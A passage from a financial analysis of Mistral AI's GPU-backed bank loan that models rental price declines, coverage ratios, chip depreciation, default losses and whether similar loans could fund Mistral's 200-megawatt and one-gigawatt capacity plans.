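Prices have fallen by much more than 16% before. Introl's *Secondary GPU Markets* reports that on-demand prices at the largest cloud companies were 44% below their 2024 level after more than 300 new providers entered the market in 2025. The same fall would cut a price of $6.75 to $3.78 and lower the ratio at 80% use to 1.19. It would cut a price of $4.00 to $2.24 and lower the ratio to 0.49.

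If Mistral signs a long contract at $4.00, the banks have a thin margin, but the price can't fall until the contract ends. One-year contracts at $6.75 would leave a much larger margin at first, but none of it is certain after the first year.

Suppose Mistral sells by the year, starts at $6.75, and has to accept 25% less each year:

| Year | Price per GPU-hour | Coverage ratio | Surplus or shortfall ($ million) |
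|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.75 | 2.56 | +328 |
| 2 | $5.06 | 1.78 | +165 |
| 3 | $3.80 | 1.20 | +42 |
| 4 | $2.85 | 0.77 | −50 |
| 5 | $2.14 | 0.44 | −118 |

The project earns $535 million more than it needs in the first three years but falls $168 million short in the last two. The banks get everything they are owed if the early surplus stays in the project's accounts, but may not if Mistral withdraws it. Tests based on forecasts are therefore more useful to the banks here than tests based on last year's results.

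### Late opening and idle GPUs

During a delay, interest would accrue, and probably rent too, while the GPUs earned nothing. At 8.5%, interest on the full loan is $5.9 million a month, and the colocation rent assumed earlier adds $5.1 million. A three-month delay would cost about $33 million, besides the lost income.

If Mistral missed its June 2026 target, the banks may have lost little, since Mistral had probably promised to cover the costs of a delay. Chip rents were much higher in October than in spring, so any unsold hours became more valuable while Mistral waited.

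Idle GPUs are a more lasting problem. Using them to train Mistral's own models protects the banks only if a take-or-pay contract obliges Mistral to pay for that time. Without one, the project could run out of money even if the GPUs were always busy.

### How fast do GPUs lose their value?

GPUs rarely wear out before their owners want to replace them. KBRA (2026), a credit rating agency, wrote that the central question is whether customers will keep using the capacity at an attractive price after their first contract ends. According to KBRA's *AI Compute Financings*, a well-placed data center with access to scarce power can stay valuable for decades, but chips can become uncompetitive much sooner, when a newer generation does more computing with the same electricity.

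Newer chips are a threat to the GB300s at Bruyères-le-Châtel because power there is limited. If Vera Rubin GPUs could earn twice as much from each megawatt, using that power for GB300s would have a growing opportunity cost, even if the GB300s still covered their running costs.

*AI Chip Lifespans*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, makes the strongest case against relying on resale. A buyer of used GPUs also needs power, cooling and experienced staff, and the companies that have these are largely the ones that would be selling their own old chips in a glut. Older GPUs would still sell, but not at prices that justify assuming a useful life of five or six years.

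The Princeton analysis also predicted that running H100s in data centers short of power would become uneconomic "at any rental price" once Blackwell chips were widespread. So far this looks wrong, since H100 rents rose in early 2026 as Blackwell chips spread.

Resale prices have held up as well. Barkr, a company that tracks the used market, put its resale price index at a record 118.2 in March 2026, up from 100 in July 2024. The index compares the same models over time, so the arrival of better chips did not inflate it. Introl reported prices of $12,000 to $18,000 for a used 80-gigabyte A100, a chip from 2020 that had cost at least $25,000 new. Both companies do business in this market, and March 2026 was the middle of a severe shortage, so prices then are a poor guide to what chips would sell for if demand fell.

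The industry is divided over how long its hardware stays useful, according to Hashrate Index, a trade publication. In the same quarter of 2025, Amazon shortened the useful life it assumes for servers in its accounts and Meta lengthened its own. The investor Michael Burry estimated that companies had understated their depreciation by about $176 billion. Hashrate Index found that GPUs keep some economic value for five to seven years or more, but that used H100s went from selling for $50,000 at the height of the shortage to selling at steep discounts when supply recovered.

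Lenders have mostly been cautious and typically want repayment within three to five years, according to *AI chip financing* by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The paper analyses a $500 billion leasing plan that Nvidia announced in August 2026. Nvidia is more confident and guarantees that the leased chips will keep at least 25% of their original value. It points out that customers still use six-year-old A100 chips. Pinsent Masons warns that more efficient AI models could quickly reduce demand for older chips.

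Mistral's purchase came before this plan, and nothing suggests that the guarantee covers it, but 25% is a useful benchmark. A quarter of the $69,000 per GPU that Data Gravity found for a full rack is $17,250. In the 8.5% example, Mistral would still owe about $27,000 per GPU after three years and $14,000 after four. If the chips fell to a quarter of their price, the banks could recover what they were owed by selling them only in the last year or so of the loan.

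GB300s may also be harder to sell than A100s because far fewer data centers can house them. A GB300 rack needs liquid cooling and well over 100 kilowatts, while many A100s are in ordinary servers that fans can cool.

### If Mistral itself gets into trouble

Suppose again that Mistral pays for half the hours in the example with 80% use at $4.00. If it stopped paying and nobody replaced it, the coverage ratio would fall from 1.29 to 0.38.

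This risk was more serious when Mistral borrowed than it is now. The €3 billion Mistral raised in September is about 16 times the yearly payments in the example, although Mistral also plans to spend it on research, expansion and more computing power.

Mistral may depend on investors to repay the banks, which is less reassuring. If it pays for its training hours with money from share sales, the loan is safe as long as people want to own shares in AI companies. If they lost interest, GPU rents could also fall and many used GPUs could come up for sale. The banks could then face lower income from customers, less valuable collateral and a parent company short of money, all at the same time.

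Central banks worry about this on a much larger scale. The ECB sees similarities between the AI industry's rapid shift to debt and the dotcom and subprime bubbles, according to Lichtenberg's *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (2026). The ECB counted more than $4 trillion of AI commitments that large technology companies do not report as debt. The Bank of England warned on 26 November that the scale and breadth of AI financing make the financial system more vulnerable to setbacks, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026.

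These warnings concern the whole financial system rather than Mistral in particular. Mistral's loan equals less than 0.3% of those bonds, and its failure would hardly affect the system. The danger for the seven banks is that trouble among much larger borrowers could lower the price of computing time in France.

KBRA's *AI Credit* suggests judging a loan less by the hardware than by how durable the income is. The agency therefore examines contracts, power costs, the lenders' rights, and whether another operator could run the machines. On the published evidence, Mistral's loan finances modern hardware for a single large user, but outsiders can't assess the other factors.

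### Who would lose what in a default?

A fall in income would not immediately cause a missed payment. Suppose that after two years, when Mistral owes $538 million, the price drops to $3.00 at 80% use. The project would then be $35 million short each year. A reserve of six months' payments, or $105 million, would cover the gap for three years, the remaining term of the loan.

But a ratio of 0.83 would breach any normal minimum, so the banks could declare a default much earlier. They would probably negotiate first. Mistral could add cash to protect its investment, or the banks could give it more time in return for a higher interest rate.

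If that failed, the banks could take over the project and either bring in a new operator or sell the GPUs. This illustration ignores legal costs, downtime and any cash left in the reserve:

| What the banks do with the GPUs | Recovered | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Run them with a new operator at $3.00 and 80% use | All $538 million, about a year late | Nothing |
| Sell them for 50% of their original price | $476 million | $62 million |
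| Sell them for 25% | $238 million | $300 million |
| Sell them for 10% | $95 million | $443 million |

Keeping the cluster running is by far the best option if somebody can do it. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner therefore advises lenders to ensure there is enough cash to cover a period without income. With $538 million outstanding, interest and rent would cost about $9 million a month while the GPUs were idle.

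Mistral would take the first loss in a default. It would get back none of its own contribution, $274 million in the earlier example, unless the banks recovered more than they were owed. It would also lose the cluster it trains its models on, though it could rent computing time cheaply if falling prices had caused the default. It would have to pay any amount it had guaranteed as well.

The banks would bear the next losses. If they had lent equal amounts, a $300 million loss would cost each of them $43 million, which would not endanger any of them. Bpifrance and La Banque Postale would together lose $86 million, and the French public would bear most of that.

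Two of the lenders, BNP Paribas and Bpifrance, are also shareholders in Mistral AI, so if Mistral collapsed they would lose money on their shares as well as on the loan. Mistral's September 2026 list of investors shows that Bpifrance and BNP Paribas's corporate and investment arm already held shares and took part in the new funding round.

Eclairion is better protected than its role as landlord suggests. If Mistral could not pay, the banks would have to cover the rent to keep the GPUs running. If they stopped, Eclairion could offer the site to another tenant, and its power supply is hard to find elsewhere. Nvidia would keep whatever it had already received for the chips, but its Mistral shares would lose value, and the 13,800 used GPUs might compete with its new ones.

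Customers who had paid in advance could lose that money if the operating company went bankrupt. Those with long contracts who pay monthly would probably keep their service, because the banks would need their payments more than anyone else would.

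## Can loans like this pay for Mistral's larger plans?

Mistral wants to secure 200 megawatts of capacity across Europe by the end of 2027, according to Linklaters. In August 2026 Mistral announced plans to build up to one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) by 2030. Bruyères-le-Châtel has 44 megawatts, so the first target is about four and a half times the site's capacity and the second is almost 23 times its capacity.

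A few more loans like the one in March could pay for much of the first target. One gigawatt would cost far more than seven banks are likely to lend to a company of Mistral's size, unless customers with strong credit promise to pay for most of the computing time.

### What the targets would cost

The simplest estimate divides the loan by the site's capacity:

$830 million ÷ 44 megawatts ≈ $18.9 million per megawatt

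At that rate, Mistral would have to borrow $3.8 billion for 200 megawatts and about $19 billion for one gigawatt.

These figures are probably too low. The 44 megawatts may include power for other chips or spare capacity, since the GPUs bought with the loan and their network probably draw only about 31 megawatts. The loan may not cover the full cost of the hardware either. At the $80,000 per GPU assumed earlier, the cluster would cost about $1.1 billion. Correcting for both nearly doubles the estimate:

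| Method | Per megawatt | 200 MW | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan divided by 44 MW | $18.9 million | $3.8 billion | $18.9 billion |
| Loan divided by 31 MW | $26.8 million | $5.4 billion | $26.8 billion |
| Assumed full hardware cost divided by 31 MW | $35.6 million | $7.1 billion | $35.6 billion |

The last row is the best guide to the money Mistral needs from all sources, though it leaves out buildings and grid connections, which landlords provide in return for rent. It also assumes that future chips will cost as much per megawatt as GB300s. Mistral plans to install Vera Rubin GPUs in Sweden, and those may cost more or less.

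Mensch's own estimate suggests that the last row is about right. At 31 megawatts for every 13,800 GPUs, a gigawatt would support about 445,000. If each cost $27,750 a year to own and run, as in the earlier example, the total would be $12.4 billion a year. Mensch put the figure at about $10 billion.

Mistral's investment program is €4 billion, or $4.6 billion at the March exchange rate. That would be enough for 200 megawatts going by the first row of the table, but only about 129 megawatts going by the last. However, Mistral may rent some of the 200 megawatts, or a customer such as Microsoft may pay for some of the chips in advance.

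Mistral would also have to keep spending after it reached one gigawatt. FW.MEDIA pointed out that an infrastructure company has to replace its GPUs before they become too old. If Mistral's GPUs last five years, replacing a fifth of them each year would cost about $7 billion at today's prices.

### Where the capacity would be

Mistral has announced three sites besides Bruyères-le-Châtel:

| Site | Size | Owner | Planned date | Latest status |
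|---|---|---|---|---|
| Les Ulis, south of Paris | 10 MW, for inference | Unclear | Third quarter of 2026 | Opening unconfirmed |
| Borlänge, Sweden | 23 MW at first | EcoDataCenter | 2027 | Construction of the campus began in September 2025 |
| Fouju, southeast of Paris | Up to 1,400 MW | Campus IA, a joint venture of MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia | Early 2028 for the first part | Six legal challenges as of November 2026 |

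Mistral will again be a tenant at Borlänge, Sweden. BeBeez's *French AI firm Mistral signs $1.2bn deal to build EcoDataCenter facility* (2026) describes a €1.2 billion investment on the site of a former paper mill, though its headline gives the figure in dollars. heise reported that the data center would initially provide 23 megawatts of computing power.

The €1.2 billion works out to about $60 million per megawatt, more than three times what the banks lent per megawatt at Bruyères-le-Châtel. This doesn't necessarily mean that Swedish capacity is three times as expensive, because the money probably also covers construction, years of rent or later expansion. The loan alone can therefore be a misleading measure of what a site costs.

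With Les Ulis and the first part of Borlänge, Mistral would have 77 megawatts. If it also took all 60 megawatts that Eclairion expects by 2027, it would have 137, still 63 short of its first target. EcoDataCenter could supply the rest, since it plans 250 megawatts at Borlänge in the first phase, but its customers also include CoreWeave and the translation company DeepL.

Because Mistral's goal is to "secure" capacity, a signed lease could count before any GPU is running, and Mistral would not have to borrow for the chips until later. Judging by the announced sites, it looks doubtful that Mistral will have 200 megawatts in operation by the end of 2027.

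Reaching one gigawatt depends mostly on the Fouju campus. Its four shareholders announced it in *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025), with the construction group Bouygues and the electricity company EDF among their partners. The grid operator RTE (2026) agreed to supply 240 megawatts by the end of 2027, followed by a 700-megawatt stage before the end of 2029. The contract was the first under a new fast-track procedure for a small number of suitable sites.

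Mistral can't count all of Fouju as its own capacity. Mensch said Mistral's stake is very small, and Thibaud Desfossés, who runs Campus IA, said the campus would serve large cloud and AI companies in general. The joint venture will need to finance the buildings, and its tenants may have to finance the chips. Filling the first 240 megawatts with its own GPUs would cost Mistral about $8.5 billion at the highest rate in the table.

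Environmental groups have filed six legal challenges against the project, according to *L'Institut Paris Région prévient que la puissance des data centers franciliens pourrait* (2026), in which the automated news service Le Fil IA summarizes a Le Monde article. The summary doesn't specify which permits the groups are contesting or what stage the cases have reached.

In France, a legal challenge does not normally stop construction by itself, but lenders often wait until a permit can no longer be appealed. Banks financing chips for Fouju would have the same reason to wait as banks financing the building, because GPUs lose value and earn nothing without a powered site. The challenges could therefore delay loans even if Campus IA kept building.

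### The European Investment Bank's proposal

The European Investment Bank (EIB) is considering a loan of about €1 billion towards a €3 billion Mistral project. The EIB notice describes computing capacity in France and Sweden but doesn't specify the sites or the number of megawatts. At the highest cost per megawatt in the table, €3 billion would pay for roughly 97 megawatts of hardware. It would pay for less if the total also includes construction and running costs, which the notice suggests it does.

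The EIB has been appraising the proposal since 18 May 2026. Its board has to approve a loan before the bank can sign it, and neither an approval nor a signing had become public by early December. The amounts could still change.

Mistral would have to find the other €2 billion elsewhere. If lenders together covered 75% of the project, as in the earlier example, Mistral would provide €750 million and other banks €1.25 billion, about 1.7 times the March loan. The €3 billion is more likely to cover new chips than to include those at Bruyères-le-Châtel, because the EIB began its appraisal seven weeks after Mistral announced the March loan. If it does include them, banks have already lent €722 million of the total.

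The EIB can usually lend more cheaply than commercial banks because its credit rating is excellent. If it charged 5% instead of 8.5% on a five-year loan of €1 billion, Mistral would pay about €23 million less each year. The EIB could also give Mistral longer to repay, which would reduce the annual payments further, but a ten-year loan for GPUs could easily outlast the income from them.

In its notice, the EIB attributes low European investment in AI computing to high upfront costs and the uncertainties about demand and useful life described earlier. The March loan meant Mistral didn't need all the money upfront, but it didn't reduce either uncertainty.

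The notice doesn't prove that commercial banks have refused to lend more, because a public lender has to justify its involvement and so has a reason to emphasize what the market fails to fund. Still, if the EIB lends, the next project will be weaker evidence that European AI computing can attract money on commercial terms than the March loan was.

### What the share sale adds

Mistral announced a €3 billion share sale on 8 September 2026. According to the company, Samsung led the sale, with the investment firm PSG Equity and the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund as co-leads. The new investors also included BlackRock's funds, the investment firm Advent and the state of Luxembourg.

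Mistral's existing shares rose about 54% in value in a year, according to FW.MEDIA's calculation. The company's headline valuation rose by about 80%, from €11.7 billion to more than €21 billion, but the new figure includes the €3 billion that investors had just paid in. Mistral didn't disclose whether earlier shareholders sold some of their shares in the funding round. If they did, that part of the €3 billion went to them and not to the company.

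Selling shares helps Mistral borrow because the money can pay for its own contribution to each project. If Mistral had to contribute 25%, the highest estimate implies it would need about $1.8 billion for 200 megawatts and $8.9 billion for one gigawatt. The September round raised about $3.5 billion, which could cover the first amount but only about 40% of the second.

Not all of that money will go into chips. Mistral's announcement puts research before computing capacity and international expansion. Johan Bergqvist, the company's chief financial officer, also emphasized models and research when he spoke to Landauro and Howcroft for *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*. He said Mistral might go public one day but had no ongoing discussions about it.

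Mistral could not plausibly fund a gigawatt of computing capacity by selling shares alone. The hardware would cost about $36 billion, and investors valued the entire company at $24 billion. Landauro and Howcroft put the valuation of its American competitor Anthropic at $965 billion. At that valuation, Anthropic could raise almost four times the cost of the hardware by selling a stake of about 14%, as Mistral did.

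To reach its 2030 target, Mistral therefore has to borrow or get customers to pay early. Microsoft took no part in the share sale, but its multibillion-dollar order may do more to help Mistral borrow than an investment would have. The five companies that bought European Compute Units could help in the same way. No further loan to Mistral had become public by early December 2026.

### Could Mistral repeat the March loan?

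Linklaters called the loan both "bespoke" and a "scalable funding model", and both descriptions can be partly right. The lawyers can reuse much of the paperwork, and the banks now know how to check a GPU project. Borlänge also resembles Bruyères-le-Châtel: in both, Mistral brings the GPUs to a site that another company owns.

The banks would find it harder to rely on Mistral again as the main user. If Mistral borrowed for five more clusters and promised to use most of each, all six loans would depend on the same company and could fail together, even though each had its own legal borrower and collateral.

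The annual payments show how quickly this becomes a problem. On the earlier assumption of 8.5% interest over five years, and with the lowest estimate of the amount borrowed, they would be:

| Capacity | Borrowed | Annual payments |
|---|---|---|
| 44 MW | $830 million | $211 million |
| 200 MW | $3.8 billion | $960 million |
| 1 GW | $18.9 billion | $4.8 billion |

Bergqvist said that Mistral was on track for $1 billion of annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026. The payments for 200 megawatts would take nearly all of that revenue, before salaries, electricity or rent. The Decoder's *Mistral AI borrows 830 million dollars to operate a new data center* already described the first loan as a risk for Mistral and the banks because the company was unlikely to make a profit soon.

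Mensch estimates that one gigawatt of capacity would bring in $20 billion a year, which would easily cover payments of $4.8 billion. To reach that figure with 500,000 GPUs in use 80% of the time, Mistral would have to earn about $5.70 per hour of use from each GPU, well above the roughly $4.00 on six-year GB300 contracts in July 2026. It may earn more than the rental price when it also sells access to its models. But if it only rents out GPUs on the long contracts that lenders prefer, Mensch's estimate looks too high.

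The number of loans would be a problem too. To finance one gigawatt at the March rate, Mistral would need about 22 more loans of the same size by the end of 2030, or one every two to three months. If the same seven banks shared all 23 loans equally, each would have lent about $2.7 billion, compared with $119 million in March. Banks limit how much they lend to a single borrower, and most of the loans would be outstanding at the same time, so Mistral would also need to borrow from investment funds and bond buyers, as CoreWeave and Nscale have done.

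Mistral would need only about three and a half more loans of this size to reach 200 megawatts. Even if the true cost is twice as high, a larger group of banks could realistically lend that much, especially with €1 billion from the EIB. The March loan is therefore a plausible model for funding the 2027 target. Similar loans could also fund part of a gigawatt, but in their present form they could not be the main source of money.

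### What the next lenders would need to see

The first cluster will soon provide evidence that the seven banks did not have in March. New lenders will want to know whether all 13,800 GPUs are running, how many of their hours customers pay for, and whether the project has met its coverage ratio for several quarters. Mistral has published none of this, but it can show lenders the figures privately. If the project has needed extra cash from Mistral, a second loan on the same terms would be hard to get.

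Lenders should also ask for more outside customers. The remaining 156 megawatts of the 2027 target would require about $2.9 billion of borrowing at the March rate. To repay that in five years with a coverage ratio of 1.3, the new clusters would need an income of about $1.4 billion a year:

$748 million of loan payments × 1.3 + $404 million of running costs ≈ $1.4 billion

This is more than the total annual recurring revenue Mistral expected to have at the end of 2026. If outside customers supplied half of this amount, their contracts would have to be worth about $3.4 billion over five years. Microsoft's order could cover much of that, depending on its size, its length and whether Microsoft can cancel it.

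Evidence about the chips' later value will take longer to appear. The fall in rents in November 2026 gives new lenders a reason to ask for faster repayment or a larger contribution from Mistral. They could offer better terms once GB300 customers start renewing their first contracts, because the renewal prices will show what the chips earn when they are no longer new.

The late start at Bruyères-le-Châtel is a good reason for lenders to make power a separate condition. They could use a delayed-draw loan, like CoreWeave's, and release the money for each group of GPUs only after the site has power and customers have signed.
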